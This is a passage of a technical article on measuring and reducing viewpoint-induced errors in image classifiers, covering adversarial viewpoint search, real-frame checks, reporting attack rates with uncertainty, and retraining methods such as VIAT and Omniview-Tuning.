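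The problem arose even though the NeRFs generally rendered well. The median NeRF reached 33.5 dB, a typical error of 2% of the brightness range, partly because the backgrounds were plain. Generators that work from a single photograph have a typical error of nearly 4%, even for small changes in viewpoint. A search can evidently find misleading images even when the average image is very good.

Dong and colleagues expected their entropy term to reduce this problem, because a rendering fault is unlikely to mislead a classifier across a whole region of viewpoints. The term narrowed the gap between generated and reference images in all four comparisons that involved rotation, for example from 14 points to 4 for ViT-B/16 with both kinds of movement. But the gap grew in the two translation-only comparisons, from 16 to 21 points for ResNet-50 and from 24 to 27 for ViT-B/16.

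Some of the published examples fall between confirmation and refutation. ResNet-50 labelled an apple as a tennis ball in both pictures, with a probability of 98% for the generated view and 73% for the reference image. It labelled a forklift as a rocking chair in the generated view and as a folding chair in the reference image. It labelled a street sign as a spatula in the generated view but correctly in the reference image. The reference image therefore failed to confirm the error, but the probability of "street sign" was only 12%, compared with 95% from an ordinary viewpoint. Testers should record these probabilities because a count of labels would not show how close the classifier came to an error.

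Several of ViewFool's other results come only from generated views. Viewpoints found with ResNet-50 caused error rates of 60% to 90% in nine other networks. When rotation was limited to a quarter of its full range, ResNet-50's error at the centre of the distribution was still 79%. It was 85% when the camera could move only in ways equivalent to rotating, shifting, scaling or cropping the flat picture, so many of the errors probably don't depend on seeing a new side of the object.

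### Trials with a phone camera

Dong and colleagues also tested eight physical objects: two warplanes and a school bus (presumably toys, since each object stood on white paper), a pineapple, a keyboard, a shoe, an orange and a French loaf. They took 100 pictures of each object with a handheld phone, fitted a NeRF and ran ViewFool against ResNet-50. Because it is hard to hold a phone at an exact position and angle, they filmed a short video around each viewpoint ViewFool found and extracted 100 frames.

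ResNet-50 mislabelled every frame of one warplane, the bus, the keyboard and the shoe. It also mislabelled 99 frames of the loaf, 95 of the pineapple and 81 of the other warplane. It mislabelled no frames of the orange, perhaps because an orange looks much the same from all sides.

A fault in the NeRF can't explain errors in real video. The errors also don't depend on one exact camera position, since they persisted while the phone moved around the target. The trials provide less evidence about how common such errors are. The hundred frames from each short video are nearly identical, so the experiment amounts to eight trials rather than 800. It also has no control videos from randomly chosen viewpoints, and neither does AdvDreamer's physical test. ResNet-50 might do badly on a toy bus from many unusual angles, whether or not a search picked them.

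The wrong labels were more consistent for some objects than for others. The bus was labelled a harmonica in the generated view and in all four printed video frames. The warplane in the same figure was labelled a pinwheel in the generated view, but a chime, a go-kart and a mower in the video frames. The warplane video confirms that the viewpoint is difficult, but not the particular error the search found. ResNet-50 labelled one frame of the keyboard "space bar", which is an ImageNet category and arguably a correct description of part of the picture.

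A second set of trials used a chair, another keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light in their normal surroundings. ViewFool found viewpoints that misled ResNet-50 in photographs of all four, but Dong and colleagues show only example pictures and give no count of frames.

None of these trials tested a small step away from an ordinary photograph. A tester could do this at home with a tripod and a sliding mount. They would photograph a scene, run the search on that photograph, move the camera to the position the search returned and take several pictures there. The tester should match the object's shift in pixels to the shift in the generated view, not the nominal distance in centimetres. Two extra sets of pictures make the result easier to interpret:

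- A second photograph from the original position shows whether camera noise or a change in the daylight is enough to change the label.
- Photographs after random steps of the same length show how often the classifier fails without a search.

Such a test needs a fair number of scenes. Suppose a tester photographs 40 scenes, the search finds errors near 16 of them, and real pictures confirm 10 of those. The confirmed share is 63%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 85%.

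### Comparing real frames with each other

Existing video can replace the generator. CO3D, which Meta AI (2021) released for research on 3D reconstruction and view synthesis, contains 1.5 million frames from nearly 19,000 videos of objects in 50 categories, or about 80 frames per video. If the frames are evenly spaced around a full circle, neighbouring frames are about 4.6 degrees apart, or 16 cm for a camera two metres from the object. The dataset includes the camera position for every frame, so a tester can take a frame that the classifier labels correctly and check whether it mislabels any frame within, say, ten degrees. The share of starting frames with a mislabelled neighbour is an attack rate based entirely on real images, though it covers only positions the camera passed through.

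Abbas and Deny used CO3D to measure average accuracy rather than errors near a given frame. They sampled 1,000 frames from each of ten categories shared with ImageNet. The networks' accuracy fell by an average of 5.2% on CO3D, only half of the 10.4% they lost between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The four networks that lost almost no accuracy on CO3D were two versions of CLIP, one Noisy Student network and one SWAG network, all trained on at least 300 million images.

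An average over randomly sampled frames can hide a few very bad viewpoints. Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for such viewpoints with nine vision models. They gave each view *v* an instability score, the average difference between its features and those of its neighbours:

*I*(*v*) = (1/|*N*|) Σᵤ *d*(*f*(*v*), *f*(*u*))

Here *f*(*v*) is the list of numbers that the model computes from view *v*, *N* is the set of neighbouring views *u*, and *d* is the cosine distance, which is zero when two lists point in the same direction. A view counted as unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile for that model and dataset.

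Michalkiewicz and colleagues then sorted the unstable views into two groups. In "accidental" views, the camera's position hides the object's structure, as when a painting is photographed edge-on. The other group, which they call out-of-distribution, includes objects that appear upside down and, on CO3D, some blurred frames. "Unusual" is a safer name for this group, because the sorting relies on the model's features and a visual inspection of samples, not on the models' training data.

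Choosing among category names, CLIP correctly labelled 78.6% of the stable CO3D frames, 68.5% of the unusual ones and 48.4% of the accidental ones. Only about 3% of views count as unstable, so they change CLIP's overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. A network can therefore do well on CO3D on average, as Abbas and Deny found, and still often fail from some viewpoints.

Most of the nine models can't compare pictures with category names. To test all nine the same way, Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a single linear layer on each model's features and tested it on CO3D objects not used in training.

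| Model | Stable views | Unusual views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 98.8% | 95.2% | 77.5% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.7% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
| DeiT III | 96.1% | 74.6% | 73.5% |
| DINO | 96.7% | 83.4% | 70.2% |
| DINOv2 | 98.9% | 84.0% | 77.5% |
| DreamSim | 98.8% | 93.1% | 77.0% |
| MAE | 94.0% | 90.3% | 66.5% |
| ViT trained with SAM | 93.9% | 73.8% | 64.1% |
| SigLIP | 99.9% | 99.1% | 81.2% |

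On stable views, CLIP's accuracy is 20 points higher here than when it chose among category names, so many of its earlier errors came from matching pictures to words rather than from the viewpoint. On unusual views, the loss in accuracy ranges from less than one point for SigLIP to more than 21 for DeiT III. On accidental views, every model loses at least 12 points, partly due to the images themselves, since people also find edge-on or hidden objects hard to recognise.

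Each model has its own set of unstable views, so the table doesn't compare the models on the same pictures. The models agreed moderately on which views were accidental but very little on which were unusual. The average overlap between two models' unusual sets, measured as shared views divided by all views in either set, was 0.12. For two sets of equal size, that means only about a fifth of the views in one are also in the other. A tester who wants to know where a second classifier fails will therefore have to run the search again on that classifier.

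The results come from real frames, but they report accuracy only for groups of views and don't show how often a correctly labelled frame has a mislabelled neighbour. All nine models also date from 2023 or earlier, so anyone interested in a current classifier would have to run it on the same frames.

The 2025 abstract by Madan and colleagues extends their findings to CO3D but doesn't describe how they used the dataset, which determines how much the claim adds. Errors on recorded frames would not involve a generator. If CMA-Search ran on generated views of CO3D objects, the generator could have caused the errors, as in the ImageNet experiment, unless recorded frames from matching viewpoints confirmed them.

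### Checking a generator against recorded frames

A tester can also use CO3D to find out how often a particular generator's errors hold up. The tester gives the generator one frame, requests the view from the position of a neighbouring frame, and runs the classifier on both the generated view and the real neighbour. CO3D includes 3D point clouds as well as camera positions, so the tester can set the scale for each frame in the same way that Tucker and Snavely did with tracked points. In an invented example with 1,000 pairs, all starting from correctly labelled frames, the counts might be:

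| | Real neighbour labelled correctly | Real neighbour mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Generated view labelled correctly | 910 | 15 |
| Generated view mislabelled | 45 | 30 |

The error rate is 7.5% on the generated views and 4.5% on the real images. Only 30 of the 75 errors on generated views also occur on the real images, and a third of the 45 errors on real images don't occur on the generated views. ViewFool's published rates give only the row and column totals of such a table, so they can only be used to calculate a minimum number of unconfirmed errors.

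The share of false errors may be higher in an actual test than in these pairs, because the pairs were not chosen by a search. To imitate a search, the tester can generate views for the ten nearest frames, pick the view where the classifier gives the lowest probability to the correct label, and look up the real frame for that position. The tester should also check whether the generator was trained on CO3D, because it would then look more accurate than it is on unfamiliar photographs.

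Newer collections allow the same check on more objects. *UnCommon Objects in 3D* (Liu, 2025) describes uCO3D, which has 170,000 scenes, compared with 40,000 in the second version of CO3D. Each video was checked by hand to confirm that it goes all the way around the object, and more than 60% of the videos have a resolution of at least 1080p. The camera positions were estimated with a newer system, which matters because an error in the recorded position would make an accurate generated view look wrong. MVImgNet is larger, with 220,000 scenes. Its videos show each object only from some sides, but this is no disadvantage for small camera movements as long as the frames are close together.

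Video of this kind works best with still objects, but many ImageNet photographs show animals. To photograph a macaque from two slightly different viewpoints, a tester could mount two cameras a few centimetres apart and trigger them at the same moment.

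## Reporting the result and testing again after retraining

An attack rate depends on how many views the tester tried and on several other choices, so it means little unless the report states them.

### What to report

The example entries below are invented. They continue the earlier worked count, in which a search found errors near 80 of 200 photographs.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
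| Classifier | Version, list of labels, cropping | ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet labels, centre crop |
| Starting photographs | Source, number, share labelled correctly | 250 random validation photographs, 200 correct |
| View generator | Version, random seed, how the scale was set | SHARP, no random choices, its own depth estimate |
| Camera range | Largest step relative to the nearest surface, largest turn | 2% of the distance, no turning |
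| Search budget | Method, views per photograph, restarts | CMA-ES, at most 105 views, one run |
| Discarded images | Rejection rule and share rejected | Sharpness below 80% of the original's, 3% of views |
| Controls | Attack rate after each control | 29% after human labelling, 18% after a second generator |
| Average error | Error rate on random views in the same range | 2% |
| Worst-case error | Attack rate with its uncertainty | 40%, interval 33% to 47% |
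| Real images | Errors checked and errors confirmed | 16 checked, 10 confirmed |

If the search also turns the camera, the range needs two numbers. Park and Kim (2026), in *GS-VLA*, a method for robots whose camera has moved, combine them into one distance:

*ρ* = |**t**|/*Z*ₘᵢₙ + *θ*

Here |**t**| is the length of the step, *Z*ₘᵢₙ is the distance to the nearest surface, and *θ* is the turn in radians. A 4 cm step and a 1.4 degree turn, with the nearest surface 2 m away, give 0.020 + 0.024 = 0.044. The sum is convenient for sorting views by difficulty, but a report should give both terms because only the step uncovers hidden surfaces.

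The worst-case error can be much higher than the average error. In Dong and colleagues' tests, when ViewFool could both shift and turn the camera, ResNet-50 mislabelled 54% of random views, 89% of views drawn from the distribution that the search had learned, and 98% of views at the centre of that distribution.

### How precise an attack rate is

Madan and colleagues measured their 71% attack rate for ResNet18 with 20 rendered starting images, repeated ten times. If these were *n* = 200 independent images, the approximate 95% interval for an attack rate *p* is

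*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.71 ± 0.06

or about 65% to 77%. Their description doesn't make clear whether each repeat used new images. If all ten repeats used the same 20, and the search always ended the same way for a given image, *n* would be 20 and the interval would extend 20 points either way.

Even with 200 independent images, some differences between networks are too small to interpret. The attack rate was 45% for the Anti-Aliased Network and 53% for the Truly Shift Invariant Network. The interval for this difference is 8 ± 10 points, so either network could be better. The gap between ResNet18 and its pretrained version is 13 ± 9 points, so it is probably real. Testing two classifiers on the same photographs usually narrows the interval, because photographs that are hard for both don't add to the difference.

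The interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. Training the same network again could give a very different result, as changing the starting weights did on the artificial data. Several trained copies are therefore needed to support a claim about an architecture, but not one about a single published classifier.

A tester needs about 1,070 photographs to estimate an attack rate near 50% to within three points. SHARP could generate all the views, at 105 per photograph, in less than an hour on an A100, so there is little reason to stop at 200 photographs unless people have to label the results.

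### Consistency across nearby views

Between the average and the worst case lies a third useful measure, the probability that a classifier labels several random nearby views correctly without a single error. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used a measure of this kind for AI models that answer questions about text and images. Their test has 544 easy questions in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of *n* answers are correct, the probability that *k* answers drawn from them without replacement are all correct is

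C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They set *k* to 4 and multiplied the results for the four questions in a family, so a model had to get 16 answers right.

The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure. The variants are not views from nearby cameras, so these figures don't directly measure how models handle changes in viewpoint, but they show that a high average can hide a lot of inconsistency in current models.

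The same formula works for generated views. If a classifier labels 294 of 300 random views around a photograph correctly, its accuracy there is 98%, but the probability that it labels 20 of those views, chosen at random, all correctly is only 66%. The tester calculates this probability for each photograph and averages the results. Unlike an attack rate, the average doesn't depend on how good the search was.

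Calculating consistency from the overall accuracy instead can be badly misleading. Classifier B from the earlier example was 97.5% accurate on random views, with all its errors on views around one photograph in twenty. It gets 20 views in a row right for 95% of photographs, but would do so for only 60% if its errors were spread evenly. In *Humanity's First Exam*, errors within a family were close to independent. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, compared with the 77.4% expected if its errors were independent. Neighbouring views of an object tend to share a label, so the gap should be much larger for them.

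Because questions in a family are related, Kelly and colleagues calculated their uncertainty by bootstrapping whole families. A tester can do the same with photographs by drawing 200 at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, recalculating the score, and repeating this a thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of the scores. Resampling individual views instead of photographs would make the interval far too narrow.

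### Fixed test sets

Running a new search for every classifier is slow if each object needs its own NeRF. It is faster to save the views from one search and test every classifier on them. Dong and colleagues built ImageNet-V this way. They ran ViewFool against ResNet-50 and rendered 100 views of each of 100 objects from the distributions it found, producing 10,000 images on white backgrounds.

In a 2022 test of 40 classifiers, most were 70% to 80% accurate on views from natural angles, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. A large vision transformer scored highest, at 49.85%, after pretraining with MAE, a method that has the network fill in hidden parts of images. Swin-L, another transformer, came second at 47.40%. If the 10,000 images were independent, each score would be accurate to about one percentage point. But they show only 100 objects, with 100 views of each, and if a classifier got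 either all or none of an object's views right, its score would be accurate only to about ten points. The true uncertainty lies between these two figures, so it is unclear which of the two classifiers is more accurate.

*Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) introduced ImageNet-V+, a larger set of the same kind with about 100,000 views of 1,000 digital objects in 100 ImageNet categories. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) tested newer models on both sets in *Omniview-Tuning*. The table compares four CLIP-type models of the same size with the best classifier from the earlier tests.

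| Model | ImageNet-V | ImageNet-V+ |
|---|---|---|
| MAE with ViT-H, best of the original 40 | 49.9% | 29.4% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 60.3% | 45.8% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 65.7% | 53.2% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 | 77.3% | 66.4% |

By 2024, models had passed the 50% ceiling of 2022. But we can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement comes from better handling of viewpoint in general. ViewFool chose ImageNet-V's views because ResNet-50 failed on them, and Michalkiewicz and colleagues found little overlap between the unusual views that destabilise different models. MetaCLIP may therefore do well on ResNet-50's worst views and still fail on others.

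Selecting views with one model also biases the comparison against that model. ResNet-50 is bound to score badly on ImageNet-V, and networks that resemble it may be at a disadvantage too. It would be fairer to combine views from searches against several different classifiers and report the scores for each part separately.

The white backgrounds isolate the effect of viewpoint but leave out the clutter of ordinary photographs. Publishing a test set also allows developers to train on it, deliberately or by accident. For this reason, Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544 questions. A tester with a view generator can also guard against this by making a new test set from new starting photographs and a new search.

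Changes in viewpoint still cause errors in newer models on other tasks. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tested whether vision-language models can judge from an image how far a task has progressed. Most did substantially worse when the example images and the new image were taken from different viewpoints. Judging progress is harder than naming an object, so these results don't predict how the same models would do on ImageNet-V.

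### Retraining on the errors a search found

A natural response to a high attack rate is to add the misclassified views to the training data with their correct labels. Madan and colleagues tried this with artificial data in which each example consisted of 100 numbers. They added 20,000 errors found by CMA-Search to 100,000 training examples and retrained the network. The attack rate stayed at 1.0, meaning the search still found an error near every starting point.

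They say this is to be expected. The errors came from within the training distribution, so adding them was much like making the training set slightly larger, and the network needed far more data than that to resist the search. This explanation is only partial, because the 20,000 examples were not a random sample. They all lay where the old network was wrong, so one might expect them to help more than the same number of random examples.

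The attack rate may also have been too coarse to detect an improvement. On artificial data, CMA-Search could run for 1,500 iterations, compared with 15 on images. Even if retraining had made errors ten times rarer or moved them further away, such a long search could still have found one near every point. Madan and colleagues had found that the distance to the nearest error found grew with the size of the training set, but they don't report this distance for the retrained network, or its error rate on random points near the starting points.

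The experiment also had only one round of searching and retraining. Retraining changes the network's decision boundary, so the old network's errors may be a poor guide to where the new one fails. Adversarial training usually deals with this by searching again as the network changes.

### Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training

VIAT, the method in *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, alternates between searching and training. It looks for network weights *W* that solve

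min over *W* of Σᵢ max over *p*ᵢ of ( E[*L*(*W*, *v*)] + *βH*(*p*ᵢ) )

For each object *i*, the inner step searches for a distribution *p*ᵢ of viewpoints *v* from which the current network has a high loss *L*. The entropy term *βH* is the same as in ViewFool. The outer step then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on views from these distributions.

VIAT's search method, GMVFool, improves on ViewFool by using a mixture of 15 Gaussians for each object instead of a single Gaussian. A chair may be hard to recognise both from below and from directly above, and a single Gaussian would tend to settle on one of these regions. The network could then learn to handle that region but remain just as weak in the other.

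Repeating a full search for every object after each change to the network would take too long. VIAT does a full search at the start and then updates the distribution for only one randomly chosen object per category in each pass through the training data. It can also use one object's distribution for another in the same category, because their bad viewpoints turned out to be similar. VIAT mixes the rendered views with ImageNet photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32, which helps the network keep its accuracy on photographs.

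The training objects came from IM3D, a collection of 1,000 digital objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories. In each category, nine objects were used for training and one for testing. The next table gives accuracy on ImageNet photographs from these categories and on the views that GMVFool found for the test objects.

| Network and training | ImageNet | Views found by GMVFool |
|---|---|---|
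| ResNet-50, standard | 85.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50, with random views | 85.8% | 33.5% |
| ResNet-50, VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% |
| ViT-B/16, standard | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| ViT-B/16, with random views | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| ViT-B/16, VIAT | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by about 51 points without lowering its accuracy on ImageNet. Random views alone accounted for 25 of those points, and for 38 of the 54 points that ViT-B/16 gained. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on views of objects from more sides, whether or not a search had picked the views.

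The gains on real images were far smaller. On frames from Objectron, a collection of videos of everyday objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose by 0.5 points for shoes, 0.9 for chairs, 1.4 for mugs, 3.2 for computers and 5.5 for cameras. On CO3D, it rose from 64.7% to 66.0%, and on ObjectNet from 35.9% to 37.4%. This must be partly because these images contain fewer extreme viewpoints, which left less room for improvement. But some of the 51-point gain may also come from ResNet-50 learning how the NeRF renders objects, and we can't separate the two explanations using the published results.

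### Omniview-Tuning

VIAT needs a 3D reconstruction of every training object and repeated searches, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Omniview-Tuning replaces the search with a large collection of existing views. Ruan and colleagues gathered 4.6 million images of roughly 100,000 objects, partly by rendering digital models and partly from videos of real objects. A vision-language model generated a caption for each image. Because this model is also less accurate on unusual viewpoints, its instructions included the object's correct category.

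The training has two aims. One is CLIP's usual aim of matching each image with its caption. The other is to give all views of the same object similar features. For each object, the method calculates a central feature vector *c*ᵢ, an average that gives more weight to views with close neighbours. It then picks the five views whose features *z*ᵢⱼ are furthest from this centre and penalises their distance *d*. Apart from a margin in the distance term, the quantity to minimise is

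*L*_caption + *λ* Σᵢ Σⱼ *d*(*z*ᵢⱼ, *c*ᵢ)

where the second sum runs over the five outlying views of object *i*. Concentrating on five views saves computing time and leaves features that already agree mostly alone. Training also adjusts only a small set of added weights, 6.6 million out of 151 million parameters for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

| Test set | Content | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | After Omniview-Tuning | Change |
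|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V+ | Rendered views found by GMVFool | 37.1% | 59.5% | +22.4 |
| ImageNet-V | Rendered views found by ViewFool | 54.4% | 61.9% | +7.5 |
| OOD-CV (Pose) | Photographs of objects in unusual poses | 46.9% | 52.8% | +5.9 |
| MIRO | Objects from many sides | 33.0% | 35.4% | +2.4 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs | 66.5% | 67.8% | +1.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings | 53.6% | 45.8% | −7.8 |
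| ImageNet-R | Paintings, toys and other depictions | 61.0% | 50.3% | −10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Very small photographs | 75.8% | 65.0% | −10.8 |

The gain of 22.4 points on ImageNet-V+ is the most favourable figure in the table. The objects in ImageNet-V+ come from IM3D, which also supplied some of Omniview-Tuning's training images. The gain was a third as large on ImageNet-V, which uses a different set of objects. The bigger OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 also gained more on ImageNet-V+ (16.6 points) than on ImageNet-V (6.5 points).

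The ImageNet score is also a weak check for side effects, because Ruan and colleagues included ImageNet's training photographs in the fine-tuning. The model lost 8 to 11 points on drawings, other depictions and very small photographs. ViT-L/14 lost less, with drops of 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on ImageNet-R. A tester who retrains a classifier should therefore check its accuracy on several kinds of images not used in the retraining.

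### Why the retraining results can differ

The failure on artificial data need not conflict with the gains from VIAT and Omniview-Tuning. The attack rate on artificial data measures whether a long search finds any error, whereas the other two studies measured accuracy on a set of difficult views. After VIAT, ResNet-50 still mislabelled about 40% of the views from GMVFool's distributions. If that share were the same for every object and the errors were independent, five such views would include at least one error 92% of the time. A classifier can therefore improve greatly on difficult views while its attack rate stays close to 100%.

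The new training data also filled different gaps. ImageNet has few pictures of chairs from below, so adding such views gave ResNet-50 information it lacked, whereas the errors on artificial data came from a distribution that the training set already represented, although thinly. Objects also have more regular structure than random lists of numbers. If the same viewpoints cause errors on different chairs, what a network learns from nine chairs can help it classify a tenth.

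Small camera movements around ImageNet photographs fall between these cases. The resulting views are probably in-distribution, like those in artificial data, but they show real objects with shared structure. Neither VIAT nor Omniview-Tuning tested such movements. One could test them directly by retraining three copies of a classifier: one with misclassified nearby views, one with the same number of random nearby views, and one with the same number of additional ordinary photographs. If the first copy did no better than the second, searching for misclassified views would have added nothing to the training.

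### Testing the retrained classifier

The retrained classifier should also be tested on images from a source other than the generator that supplied its training views. If that generator smears the edges of chair legs, for example, the classifier can learn that smeared legs belong to chairs. Its attack rate with that generator will then fall, but it may handle photographs no better than before. A generator with different faults provides a better test, and recorded frames from CO3D or a similar collection are better still.

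The test after retraining must use new starting photographs and a new search, because reusing the old misclassified views would mostly test whether the classifier had memorised them. The camera range and the number of views per photograph should stay the same as in the original test.

A subtler problem is that the attack rate counts only photographs that the classifier labels correctly at the start, and retraining changes which ones these are. Take an invented test with 200 photographs:

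| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs labelled correctly | 160 | 180 |
| Of these, with an error nearby | 40 | 48 |
| Attack rate | 25% | 27% |
| Correct at the start and throughout the search, out of 200 | 60% | 66% |

Suppose the 180 include all of the original 160, and 32 of those 160 now have an error nearby. On the photographs that both versions label correctly, the attack rate has fallen from 25% to 20%. The overall rate has risen because 16 of the 20 newly recognised photographs have an error nearby. The last row avoids this problem by dividing by all 200 photographs, so a report that compares two classifiers should include it.

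### Generated views in robotics

Robotics researchers also use view synthesis to make systems less sensitive to camera position. In *View-Invariant Policy Learning via Zero-Shot Novel View Synthesis*, Tian, Wulfe and colleagues (2024) replaced the images in recorded demonstrations with generated views from random nearby positions, then trained robot control policies on the altered demonstrations. They rejected generated images whose LPIPS distance from the original was too large. On a simulated threading task with a slightly moved camera, the success rate rose from 9% to 23%. Training on the simulator's own exact views gave 53%, so the quality of the generated views mattered a great deal.

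Park and Kim leave the trained policy unchanged and use view synthesis while the robot is working. Their system uses measured depth and known camera positions to convert each image from the moved camera back into the view from the original position. In their worst group of simulated tasks, moving the camera cut one policy's success rate from 92.4% to 9.3%. For another policy, the conversion raised the success rate with a moved camera from 1.4% to 81.0%.
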